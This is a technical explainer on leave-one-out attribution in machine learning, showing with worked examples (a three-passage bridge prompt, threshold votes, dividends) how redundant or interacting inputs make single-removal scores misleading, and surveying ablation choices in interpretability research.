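# Leave-One-Out Attribution When Inputs Are Redundant

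## What leave-one-out attribution measures

Leave-one-out attribution scores how much each part of a system contributes to its output. An experimenter removes one part, runs the system again and records how much the output changes. Machine learning researchers apply the method to prompt text, neural network internals and training data, and they commonly interpret the score as the causal effect of the removed part. This interpretation fails when another part can do the same work, because removing either one alone barely changes the output.

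Suppose a language model has three short passages in its prompt, and a user asks where the engineer who designed a certain bridge was born. Passages A and B each state, in different words, that Ilse Brandt designed the bridge. Passage C states that Brandt came from Linz. The model correctly answers "Linz". Which passages caused it to give that answer?

Researchers call this problem context attribution. *ContextCite* (2024) defines it in terms of a context (here the three passages), a query, a response, and the probability that the model assigns to the response. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time.

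### Inputs, ablations and the value function

An *input* is whatever the experimenter removes and scores, here a passage. *Ablation* means removing an input or replacing its value so that it no longer carries its original information. Deleting a passage from the prompt and setting a number inside a network to zero are both ablations.

The *value function* $v(S)$ is the output score when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present and all others are absent or overwritten. For the bridge question, let the score be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. With $N$ for the set of all inputs and $\emptyset$ for no inputs, three quantities follow:

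- The *leave-one-out effect* of input $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$: what the output loses when $i$ alone goes and everything else stays.
- The *add-one-in effect* of input $i$ is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$: what the output gains when $i$ arrives with nothing else there.
- The *joint effect* of a set $T$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus T)$: what the output loses when every input in $T$ goes at once.

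The names vary by field. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey that fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, calls the first two "remove individual" and "include individual". It traces the idea of explaining by removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except for one circumstance.

Real studies seldom score answers as simply right or wrong. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of a passage $s_i$ as

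$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the query and $C$ the full context. The response stays fixed throughout. The model does not write a new answer after each deletion; the experimenter measures how probable the original answer remains. This gives a graded score, so a passage can matter a little, and the score can also be negative when a deletion makes the response more probable.

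### Three passages, eight prompts

Including or omitting each of the three passages gives eight possible prompts. The model needs C for the birthplace, and it needs A or B to identify the person.

| Passages present | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 0 |
| A, C | 1 |
| B, C | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 |

Removing A from the full prompt leaves B and C, and the answer is still right, so A's leave-one-out effect is $1 - 1 = 0$. B's effect is 0 for the same reason. Removing C leaves two statements about who designed the bridge and none about where she came from, so the answer is wrong and C's effect is $1 - 0 = 1$. By these scores, only C contributed to the answer.

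An experimenter who acted on that and deleted both A and B would lose the answer. The joint effect of A and B is $v(\{A,B,C\}) - v(\{C\}) = 1$, while their separate effects sum to 0. An experimenter couldn't detect this from the scores alone. The three scores add up to 1, which is the difference in $v$ between the full prompt and the empty one, so they would pass even a check that they account for the whole output.

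The add-one-in effects do not help either, because all three are 0 when no passage produces the answer by itself. Adding A alone has no effect because C is missing, and removing A from the full prompt has no effect because B is still there. A makes a difference only when the prompt contains C but not B, and neither score measures that case.

The table applies to a model that cannot answer without the passages, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$. If the model had learned Brandt's birthplace in training, deleting C might change nothing, and a zero for C would then reflect stored knowledge. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) bases a classification rule on this idea. The rule sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero, divides each score by their sum, and classifies a passage as supporting the response if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of passages.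 It attributes the remaining passages to the model's prior knowledge. For the bridge prompt the shares are 0, 0 and 1, so the rule would classify A and B as things the model already knew, although it knew neither. A small leave-one-out score has at least two possible causes, a copy elsewhere in the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

### Inputs that add, inputs that need each other, inputs that stand in

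Two-input cases make the pattern easier to see. In all three rows below the output with no inputs is 0.

| Relation | First alone | Second alone | Both | Leave-one-out effects | Add-one-in effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Both must be present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Either will do | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

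When the effects of inputs are additive, each input makes the same difference regardless of which others are present. Leaving one out and adding one in therefore give the same numbers, and those numbers sum to the joint effect. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) treat this as the one easy case of attribution in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, a paper on dividing an investment fund's results among the features of its strategy.

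*Interaction* means that the effect of one input depends on which other inputs are present, and the second and third rows both have it. Where both inputs must be present, each gets credit for the entire output, so the credits sum to twice the output. The excess grows with the number of inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, so each factor has a leave-one-out effect of 24, and the three effects sum to 72. In such cases the output is due to the combination as a whole and not to any smaller part of it. The share of an output that is due to a combination in this way is called the combination's dividend.

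*Redundancy* is the opposite kind of interaction. Inputs are redundant when they can stand in for one another, so that their joint effect exceeds the sum of their leave-one-out effects. The third row is the clearest example, and Moehle and colleagues use it to reject both simple methods, since leaving one out assigns too little total credit (0) and adding one in assigns too much (2).

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) subtracts the add-one-in effect from the leave-one-out effect and calls the difference the interaction effect. It is zero for an input that enters the model additively, $+1$ for each input in the second row, and $-1$ for each input in the third. Oh then labels each feature by comparing the two scores and the effect of the remaining features. The inputs in the second row are labeled "amplified" and those in the third are labeled "redundant".

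The bridge prompt is harder than any of the rows because it mixes two relations. A and B overlap, and C complements whichever of them is present. Such mixtures are common in practice. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind AI search answers, starts from the observation that retrieved sources both complement and duplicate each other. Because of the mixture, Oh's comparison also misses A and B. Both of A's scores are 0, so their difference is 0, and the comparison labels a feature with two negligible scores "inactive".

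### What a zero means

A score of zero for A is correct as a statement about a single deletion, because the answer stays the same when only A is deleted. Some researchers want this behaviour. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose a score for the information that a passage provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides, and they prove that exact duplicates both score zero. They consider this a merit, because a false instruction should not look more influential for having been pasted in twice. But the example they use to motivate the score conflicts with this result. Persons A and B give a traveller the same directions to a café, C gives different ones, and the traveller follows A and B. Sengupta and colleagues hold that a good explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing.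 No score that treats identical inputs alike can do that, and their proof implies that their score gives A zero as well.

The zeros are misleading when the question is instead where an answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether the drop in likelihood after a deletion can identify the source behind a generated claim. Across six models, leave-one-out reached an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The paper suggests that when evidence is redundant, the model can still produce the claim from another passage or from memory, so the drop is small whatever the source was.

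How often this matters depends on the text. Liu and colleagues compared the effect of deleting a whole paragraph with the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The correlation was 0.97, so within paragraphs the effects came close to adding up. This is evidence against expecting redundancy everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about exceptions. Only a few sources usually matter to an answer, so most paragraphs probably have effects near zero on both measures, and the comparison does not test for copies in other paragraphs.

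Long documents sometimes contain more than one copy of a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 145 questions, each about a single page, and found a second copy of the relevant fact for 30 of them. It then applied an existing procedure for building attribution benchmarks. The procedure masks each element of the page in turn, picks the one whose removal makes the answer least probable, and discards ambiguous cases. It kept 78 of the 115 questions without a second copy (68%) but only 11 of the 30 with one (37%). The second group is small, but if the difference is real, benchmarks built this way exclude many of the cases on which leave-one-out fails.

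### Why researchers use it

The same subtraction applies to many kinds of input. In a prompt, the inputs may be retrieved documents, instructions, the output of a software tool or single words. In a network, they may be individual units or whole layers, and ablating one can trigger self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of the loss. In a reasoning trace, they are the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In a table of medical or financial records, they are features such as age or income. A model usually cannot run with a blank column, so the experimenter fills in a value from another record. The inputs can also be training examples, which require the most computation because measuring the exact effect of leaving one out means training the model again without it.

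When the inputs are not training data, leave-one-out takes one run with all $n$ inputs in place and one rerun per input. These runs give $n + 1$ rows of the table of $v(S)$. The full table has $2^n$ rows, about a thousand for ten inputs and a billion for thirty, so methods that average over many subsets, such as the Shapley value, have to sample from it. Leave-one-out also needs no theory of what happens inside the model, only the ability to run it and score the result.

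Even $n$ reruns take a lot of compute when the prompt is long and the model large, and much recent work tries to get the same values with less. Liu and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 300 times from reusing stored computations, screening whole paragraphs before sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of model evaluations needed for a given accuracy need not grow with the length of the prompt, provided that the higher-order terms in the model's response to partial deletions shrink fast enough. The algorithm has to differentiate through the model, so it is less simple than plain deletion. Both projects try to approximate the exact leave-one-out values, so even a perfect approximation would still assign zero to both A and B.

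### From grey squares to a reference standard

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used an early version of the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how much the probability of the correct label fell. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the picture, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to text by erasing words, hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors. They also found redundancy in one set of word vectors, where a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained, another took its place and accuracy did not drop.

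Leave-one-out nevertheless became a benchmark for other methods. You et al. call it a reference for the true contribution of each feature and use it to evaluate layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of techniques that estimate importance in a single backward pass through the network. On film-review sentences, one LRP variant's scores correlated with the leave-one-out scores at 0.52 and another's at 0.22. You et al. therefore take the first variant to be the better approximation.

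In a second test, You and colleagues removed features cumulatively, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and measured the gap between the two curves. A wider gap indicates a better ranking. On longer film reviews, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14, lower than the two LRP variants it had been used to evaluate, which scored 6.36 and 6.75. Cumulative removal depends on joint effects, which single deletions need not predict, and long reviews tend to express the same opinion several times. Redundancy would produce a difference in scores like this, though they did not test for it.

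## Assumptions behind reading a removal as a causal effect

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment on one person as the difference between two potential outcomes: what happens if the person takes the treatment, and what happens if the same person does not. A leave-one-out effect has the same form. Let $x$ be one case, such as the bridge question with its three passages. Let $Y_x(1)$ be the output with input $i$ in place and $Y_x(0)$ the output with $i$ ablated, while every other input keeps its actual value. The effect of $i$ in this case is

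$$\tau_i(x) = Y_x(1) - Y_x(0) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

An experimenter with a fixed model can observe both outcomes for the same case by running it once with the input and once without it, whereas a doctor sees each patient's outcome either with or without treatment and has to estimate the other from different patients.

The experimenter decides what to remove, and nothing about the case influences that decision, so the comparison also avoids confounding, in which a common cause influences both the treatment and the outcome. Data from logs can be confounded. Suppose a search engine retrieves passage A mainly for questions about famous bridges, whose designers the model already knows from training. Answers will then be right more often when A is in the prompt, even if the model never uses A. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability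 research, describes the same problem inside a network. The activations (internal numerical values) of some layer may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, but an earlier layer may encode a different concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. Only an experiment that changes the activations can show whether they affect the refusal.

Controlling the removal solves only the problem of confounding. The measured difference still depends on what the experimenter puts in the input's place, what else the removal changes, and how the experimenter scores the output.

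### What takes the input's place

An experimenter can delete a passage from a prompt or mask it with placeholder text of the same length. A network component always outputs something, so ablating it requires choosing a replacement value. Li and Janson (2024) define the common choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and add their own, which is in the last row below.

| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | What the effect compares |
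|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | the whole output with none |
| Mean | its average over the task's prompts | this prompt's output with a typical one |
| Resample | its output on another prompt, drawn at random | this prompt's information with another's |
| Counterfactual | its output on a prompt that differs in one relevant detail | one detail with an alternative |
| Optimal | the constant that harms the model's predictions least | this prompt's information with the best uninformative value |

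Different ablation methods measure different contrasts, so their results can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, if a component outputs the same values on every prompt, zero ablation may have a large effect because later components rely on those values, while mean ablation has exactly zero effect because it replaces the values with themselves. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network.

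When a removal replaces a component's activations with those from a second prompt, the measured effect depends on which prompt is chosen. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping in activations from a prompt about the Louvre reveals which components handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence reveals which ones handle the language. If a component does the same thing on both prompts, swapping its activations shows no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from code completion in which both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them misses every component that copies the name to the end of the prompt, and mean ablation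 finds more of the mechanism.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model. It deletes information about the current prompt, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of that deletion. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later components process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by using the constant $a^*$ with the lowest expected loss, where the loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions move from the original ones. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its expected loss is the average of theirs.

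Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with zero, resample and mean ablation in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, using sentences in which Mary gives something to John and the model has to supply John's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They attribute the remainder to spoofing, which would make up almost nine tenths of the typical zero-ablation score. Optimal ablation does not help with redundancy, because it gives the smallest effect of any uninformative replacement. A component with a working backup therefore scores at least as close to zero as it does under the other three methods.

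Later studies confirm that the choice of replacement can change a conclusion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single ablations on the same naming task to rank candidates for backup components. The ranking's AUROC was 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit, the set of components that carries out a behaviour, works better on the range of inputs used to extract it. The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), two circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, found with a different replacement rule, scored 0.00 under mean ablation. A similar circuit in a third model scored 0.92.

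The circuit results probably overstate the problem for leave-one-out. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which cuts far more connections than a single removal does, and *Circuit Condensation* reports a pattern consistent with sensitivity growing as more connections are cut. Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum, and ablating a group of attention heads (components that move information between words) returned it to ordinary addition under all three replacement rules tried. Zero is also not always the worst choice. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran their search on tiny networks compiled from known algorithms. The search recovered the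 circuits perfectly with zeros and poorly with activations from corrupted prompts.

### Inputs unlike any the model normally receives

A removal can also produce an input on which the model's behaviour means little. If an experimenter deletes half of a software tool's output, the rest may be malformed, and the model's reaction to malformed text then counts as the effect of the missing half.

It is hard to intervene on a network's activations without producing combinations that normal inputs never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pair of activations whose normal values fill a disc of radius $r$. The rightmost and topmost points of the disc are both normal, but combining the horizontal value of the first with the vertical value of the second gives a point outside the disc, at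 distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates pathways that normal inputs never activate, because the model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it does not otherwise use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognise the pernicious cases. They gave four language models extra pathways that are inactive on every test prompt, then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two measures of the distance between the altered activation and normal ones detected these interventions with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Interventions that worked through an added pathway tended to produce activations closer to normal than the others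 did.

It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task. That figure does not carry over to plain ablation, because the method searches for an alteration that works and plain ablation does not. The low figures don't rule out the problem either, because Liu and Chen's check is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

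### What changes along with the input

Deleting a passage can have effects beyond the loss of its content. If passage C read "She came from Linz" and relied on passage A to identify "she", deleting A would also make C less informative, and A's score would include that loss. Deletion also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining words. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, face this problem in an experiment that varies how often two symbols occur in a prompt. Changing the counts also changes the symbols' positions, and they acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two effects.

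A control removal helps separate the specific effect of a removal from the disruption that any removal causes. Li and colleagues ablated eight attention heads selected for their role in weighing evidence, and accuracy on questions about conflicting reports fell by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by only 0.8 points, so most of the loss came from removing those particular heads.

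The definition of $\tau_i(x)$ also requires every other input to keep its actual value. Passages meet this requirement, because the text of B does not change when A is removed. Network components may not, because later ones compute their outputs from earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head responds to its removal by adding 2 more than usual. If the experimenter freezes the later head at its original output, the effect of the ablation is 3. If the later head can recompute its output, the effect is 1. Researchers call the first number a direct effect and the second a total effect. Li and colleagues follow the usual practice of letting everything downstream recompute, including the normalisation steps that rescale the network's activations.

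Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, restricts a change so that it reaches only one chosen later component. This distinguishes a component that acts on the output only through another component from one that acts directly while the other amplifies or dampens its signal. Ordinary patching cannot tell these two cases apart. An experimenter who deletes a reasoning step faces a similar choice. They can keep the later steps as the model wrote them or have the model generate them again, and the two procedures measure different effects.

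### How the output is scored

After deleting a passage, scoring the original response and generating a new one can give different results. If the original response took its wording from passage A, deleting A makes that wording less probable, so A gets a positive score. But the model might still answer "Linz" in a new response, in which case A has no effect on correctness.

Even for a fixed response, the measured effect of a removal depends on the scale. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to an answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Scoring answers as right or wrong is coarser still. When many components each contribute a little, none may look important, or one may appear responsible for the whole effect because it happened to push the answer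 over the threshold. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, since most components change it by a roughly constant amount.

Calling a score the input's *contribution* also assumes that the effects of separate removals add up. If they don't, the score measures the effect of a single removal and not a share of the output. Li and colleagues avoid this assumption by ablating whole sets of heads together and measuring the joint effect.

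### Average effects and single cases

Most studies report the average of $\tau_i(x)$ over many prompts. An average of 0.5 may mean that the input mattered completely in half of the prompts and not at all in the rest, as would happen if half of them contained a second copy of the same fact. An average of zero may result from effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish between what an average intervention shows and the claim that a component was necessary in a particular case. Replacing the activations $h_S$ of a set of components $S$ with other values $\tilde h_S$ can show that

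$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $do$ marks a value that the experimenter has set. This means that the intervention changes the distribution of outputs on average. Necessity for a single prompt $x_0$ is the claim that $y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$: for this very prompt, the output would have been different with $S$ ablated. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half admitted a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

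They also argue that a case-level claim needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This requirement seems easier to meet for a network than for a patient. With the same prompt, the same weights and no randomness in the output, a rerun produces the second potential outcome directly, provided the experimenter states the replacement value and what the network may recompute. Difficulties remain when the model samples its answers, because two runs can differ by chance, and when the claim concerns a concept such as honesty but the experimenter has only replaced some numbers that correlate with it.

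Necessity in a single case is still a narrow finding: the model may have used passage A even though "Linz" survives its deletion.

### A heart model and its missing ventricle

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, encountered this limit with medical images. They studied two models that use 32-frame ultrasound clips to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that leaves with each beat. One would expect such a model to need the ventricle. Han and Kim covered it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, because the model could respond to a black patch itself. They then subtracted the effect of covering an equally large region elsewhere.

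Covering the ventricle moved the predictions of R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, six times as much as covering the control region. For VideoMAE, a video transformer, it moved them only twice as much. Han and Kim also covered the region that an attribution map had marked as important. In 62% of the VideoMAE cases and 13% of the R(2+1)D cases, neither covering that region nor covering the ventricle moved the prediction by more than Han and Kim's threshold.

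They explicitly do not conclude that the model doesn't use the ventricle in those cases. The model might get equivalent information from the surrounding heart muscle. It might also rely on the ventricle's position or brightness, but their replacement was designed to destroy its structure.

Another of Han and Kim's results shows redundancy directly. Experts had outlined the ventricle in only two frames of each clip, so the natural experiment is to cover it in those two. When Han and Kim did this with VideoMAE, covering the ventricle had no more effect than covering the control region, and neither ablation had any effect in 95% of cases. When they covered the ventricle in all 32 frames, so that the other 30 could no longer supply the same information, that share fell to 62%.

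### How many runs a small effect needs

Han and Kim could rule out noise as the main explanation because they repeated their ablations in independent batches. Between 90% and 98% of the variation in their measurements reflected real differences between cases. Experiments that count how many times a model does something are often much less precise.

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 90% of its runs, and in 85% after an experimenter removes one sentence from the prompt. With 100 independent runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is

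$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.047,$$

or 4.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect. An experimenter who observed exactly the true difference of 5 points would report a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 14. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the effect less than one time in five. To detect it 80% of the time, the number of runs per condition has to be

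$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 680.$$

Scoring ten sentences this way takes about 7,500 runs across eleven conditions, one with the full input and ten with one sentence removed. Measuring the probability of a fixed response avoids the randomness of sampled answers, but an average over prompts still depends on which prompts the experimenter chose.

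With 100 runs, a difference near zero could come from an irrelevant sentence, a sentence duplicated elsewhere in the prompt, or a sentence with a real five-point effect. More runs would reveal the five-point effect but would not distinguish irrelevance from redundancy, because the true leave-one-out effect is close to zero in both cases.

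## How redundancy and interaction change the leave-one-out effect

An estimate is biased when it misses its target on average, so whether a leave-one-out effect is biased depends on what it is used to estimate. It has no bias as a measure of how the output changes when only that input is removed, because it is calculated as that difference. But it can be wrong by the entire output when used to estimate how much the input contributes or whether the input would be sufficient by itself. The way the inputs combine determines the exact size of the error.

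### Splitting the output into dividends

The *dividend* $m(T)$ is the part of the output that belongs to the set $T$ as a whole and to none of its smaller subsets. For the empty set it is simply $v(\emptyset)$. For a single input it is the add-one-in effect. For two inputs it is whatever they produce together beyond the baseline and their separate effects:

$$m(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

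Larger sets continue the pattern with alternating signs:

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

Mathematicians call this calculation Möbius inversion. The output $v(S)$ is the sum of the dividends $m(T)$ over every subset $T$ of $S$.

To get the leave-one-out effect, write both $v(N)$ and $v(N \setminus \{i\})$ as sums of dividends and subtract. Every set without $i$ appears in both sums and cancels, which leaves

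$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T) = m(\{i\}) + \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \ge 2} m(T).$$

An input's leave-one-out effect is therefore its add-one-in effect plus the full dividend of every larger combination that includes it. Oh calls the sum of these dividends the interaction effect.

Adding up the effects of all inputs counts each dividend $|T|$ times, once for every member of $T$. The total output change $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ contains each dividend only once, so

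$$\sum_{i} \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\big] = v(N) - v(\emptyset) + \sum_{|T| \ge 2} (|T| - 1)\, m(T).$$

Positive dividends raise the sum of the scores above the total, and negative ones lower it below. Larger combinations have more weight because a dividend shared by ten inputs is counted ten times in the sum.

### OR, AND, copies and thresholds

When either of two inputs is enough (a logical OR), each input has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of $-1$, because the second input adds nothing once the first is present. Each leave-one-out effect is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$. When both inputs are necessary (a logical AND), each input has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1, so each leave-one-out effect is 1 and the effects sum to 2. The dividends sum to 1 in both cases.

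With $k$ identical copies, any one of which is enough, the dividends alternate in sign: $+1$ for each single copy, $-1$ for each pair, $+1$ for each triple, and so on. If $k$ is at least 2, the dividends of the sets containing any given copy sum to zero. A second copy therefore reduces the first copy's score to zero, and the score stays at zero as more copies are added.

A threshold rule covers all of these cases. Suppose the output is 1 when at least $k$ of $n$ inputs are present and 0 otherwise. A set of $t$ inputs then has the dividend

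$$m(T) = (-1)^{t-k} \binom{t-1}{k-1} \quad \text{for } t \ge k,$$

and 0 if it has fewer than $k$ members.

| Rule | Each leave-one-out effect | Each add-one-in effect | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 (OR) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 2 (AND) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 of $k$ (copies, $k \ge 2$) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ of $n$, with $1 < k < n$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
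| $n$ of $n$, with $n > 1$ | 1 | 0 | $n$ | 1 |

Suppose a motion needs five yes votes from nine members to pass. If all nine vote yes, each vote has a leave-one-out effect of 0, because the motion still passes without it. If exactly five vote yes, each of those votes has an effect of 1, even though the members who cast them voted the same way in both cases. Changing a unanimous result requires removing five votes together, or $n - k + 1$ in general, for $n$ members and a threshold of $k$. Adding a single vote to an empty count does not reveal its importance either, because one vote cannot pass the motion.

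Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) warn in an appendix to *RUDDER*, a method for crediting earlier actions with a delayed reward, that setting inputs to zero one at a time "does not recognize redundant inputs". They contrast this with integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a baseline to the actual values. For the OR of two inputs, written as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, the sensitivity to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which falls from 1 to 0 along the path, so $x_1$ gets a score of one half.

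### Cancellation in the bridge prompt

In the bridge example, passages A and B each identify the engineer and C gives her birthplace. No passage produces the answer by itself, and neither do A and B together, so all of those dividends are 0. The remaining three are

$$m(\{A,C\}) = 1, \qquad m(\{B,C\}) = 1, \qquad m(\{A,B,C\}) = -1.$$

A belongs to the first and third of these sets, so its leave-one-out effect is $1 - 1 = 0$. B's effect is also 0. C belongs to all three sets, so its effect is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. In the formula for the sum, the two pairs add $1 + 1$ and the triple subtracts $2 \times 1$, so the correction is zero and the three scores sum to the total of 1.

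Moehle and colleagues call such a match "full attribution" and require it of any good method. A match does not rule out redundancy, because positive and negative dividends can cancel each other.

Dividends can also cancel when an input's score is not zero. Suppose an input adds 1 by itself, 2 when only a second input is present, 0 when only a third is present, and 1 when both are. Its own dividend is 1, its dividends with the second and third inputs are $+1$ and $-1$, and the triple's dividend is 0. Removing the input from the full set and adding it to the empty set both give 1, as they would for a purely additive input, even though its effect depends on both of the others.

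Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, address this problem by reporting three numbers per input instead of one. They measure the marginal effect of adding an input to each subset of the other inputs. The input's unique part is the smallest of these effects, its redundant part is the add-one-in effect minus the smallest, and its synergistic part is the largest minus the add-one-in effect. An OR input gets $(0, 1, 0)$ and an AND input gets $(0, 0, 1)$, so the method separates two cases that a single average could give the same score.

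On the bridge prompt, however, the method gives A, B and C the same profile, $(0, 0, 1)$. It correctly shows that A can matter, which leave-one-out does not. But it detects no redundancy in A, because it measures redundancy only in what an input can do alone, and A can do nothing alone. Aghilar and colleagues also define a measure for pairs, the most negative interaction over all contexts. That measure detects the overlap between A and B, which occurs in the context where C is present.

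Testing pairs is not always enough. Aghilar and colleagues analyse a model that computes the parity of three random bits (whether the number of ones is odd), where an ablated bit gets a random value. With all three bits, the expected squared error is 0. If any bit is missing, the prediction is no better than a coin toss and the error is ½. Apart from the baseline, the only nonzero dividend is the triple's, which equals ½. Each bit also has a leave-one-out effect of ½, so the three effects sum to three times the triple's dividend. Because every pair has a dividend of 0, some established interaction scores are 0 for pairs. Other scores divide the triple's dividend among the pairs, giving values of size ¼ that look like interactions between two inputs.

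### Counting down from the full set

Dividends start from the empty set and add inputs. An experimenter who ablates starts at the other end, and a second set of interaction terms suits that direction better. For two inputs the term is

$$I_{ij} = \text{joint effect of } i \text{ and } j - \text{effect of } i - \text{effect of } j,$$

where the last two are leave-one-out effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, both prove the general version for networks. The joint effect of ablating a set of components equals the sum of their leave-one-out effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more.

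The dividend and $I_{ij}$ have opposite signs, which can confuse a reader who compares papers. An OR pair has a dividend of $-1$, but $I_{ij} = 1 - 0 - 0 = +1$, because ablating both inputs does more damage than the two single ablations combined. An AND pair has a dividend of $+1$ and $I_{ij} = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. Both formulas use the same outputs, but the dividend measures changes from the output with both inputs ablated, while $I_{ij}$ measures changes from the output with both present.

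*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that after a set $S$ is removed, a component's effect equals its ordinary leave-one-out effect plus every interaction term that links it to members of $S$. For the bridge prompt, A's effect is 0 while B is present, and $I_{AB} = 1$, so A's effect after B is removed is $0 + 1 = 1$.

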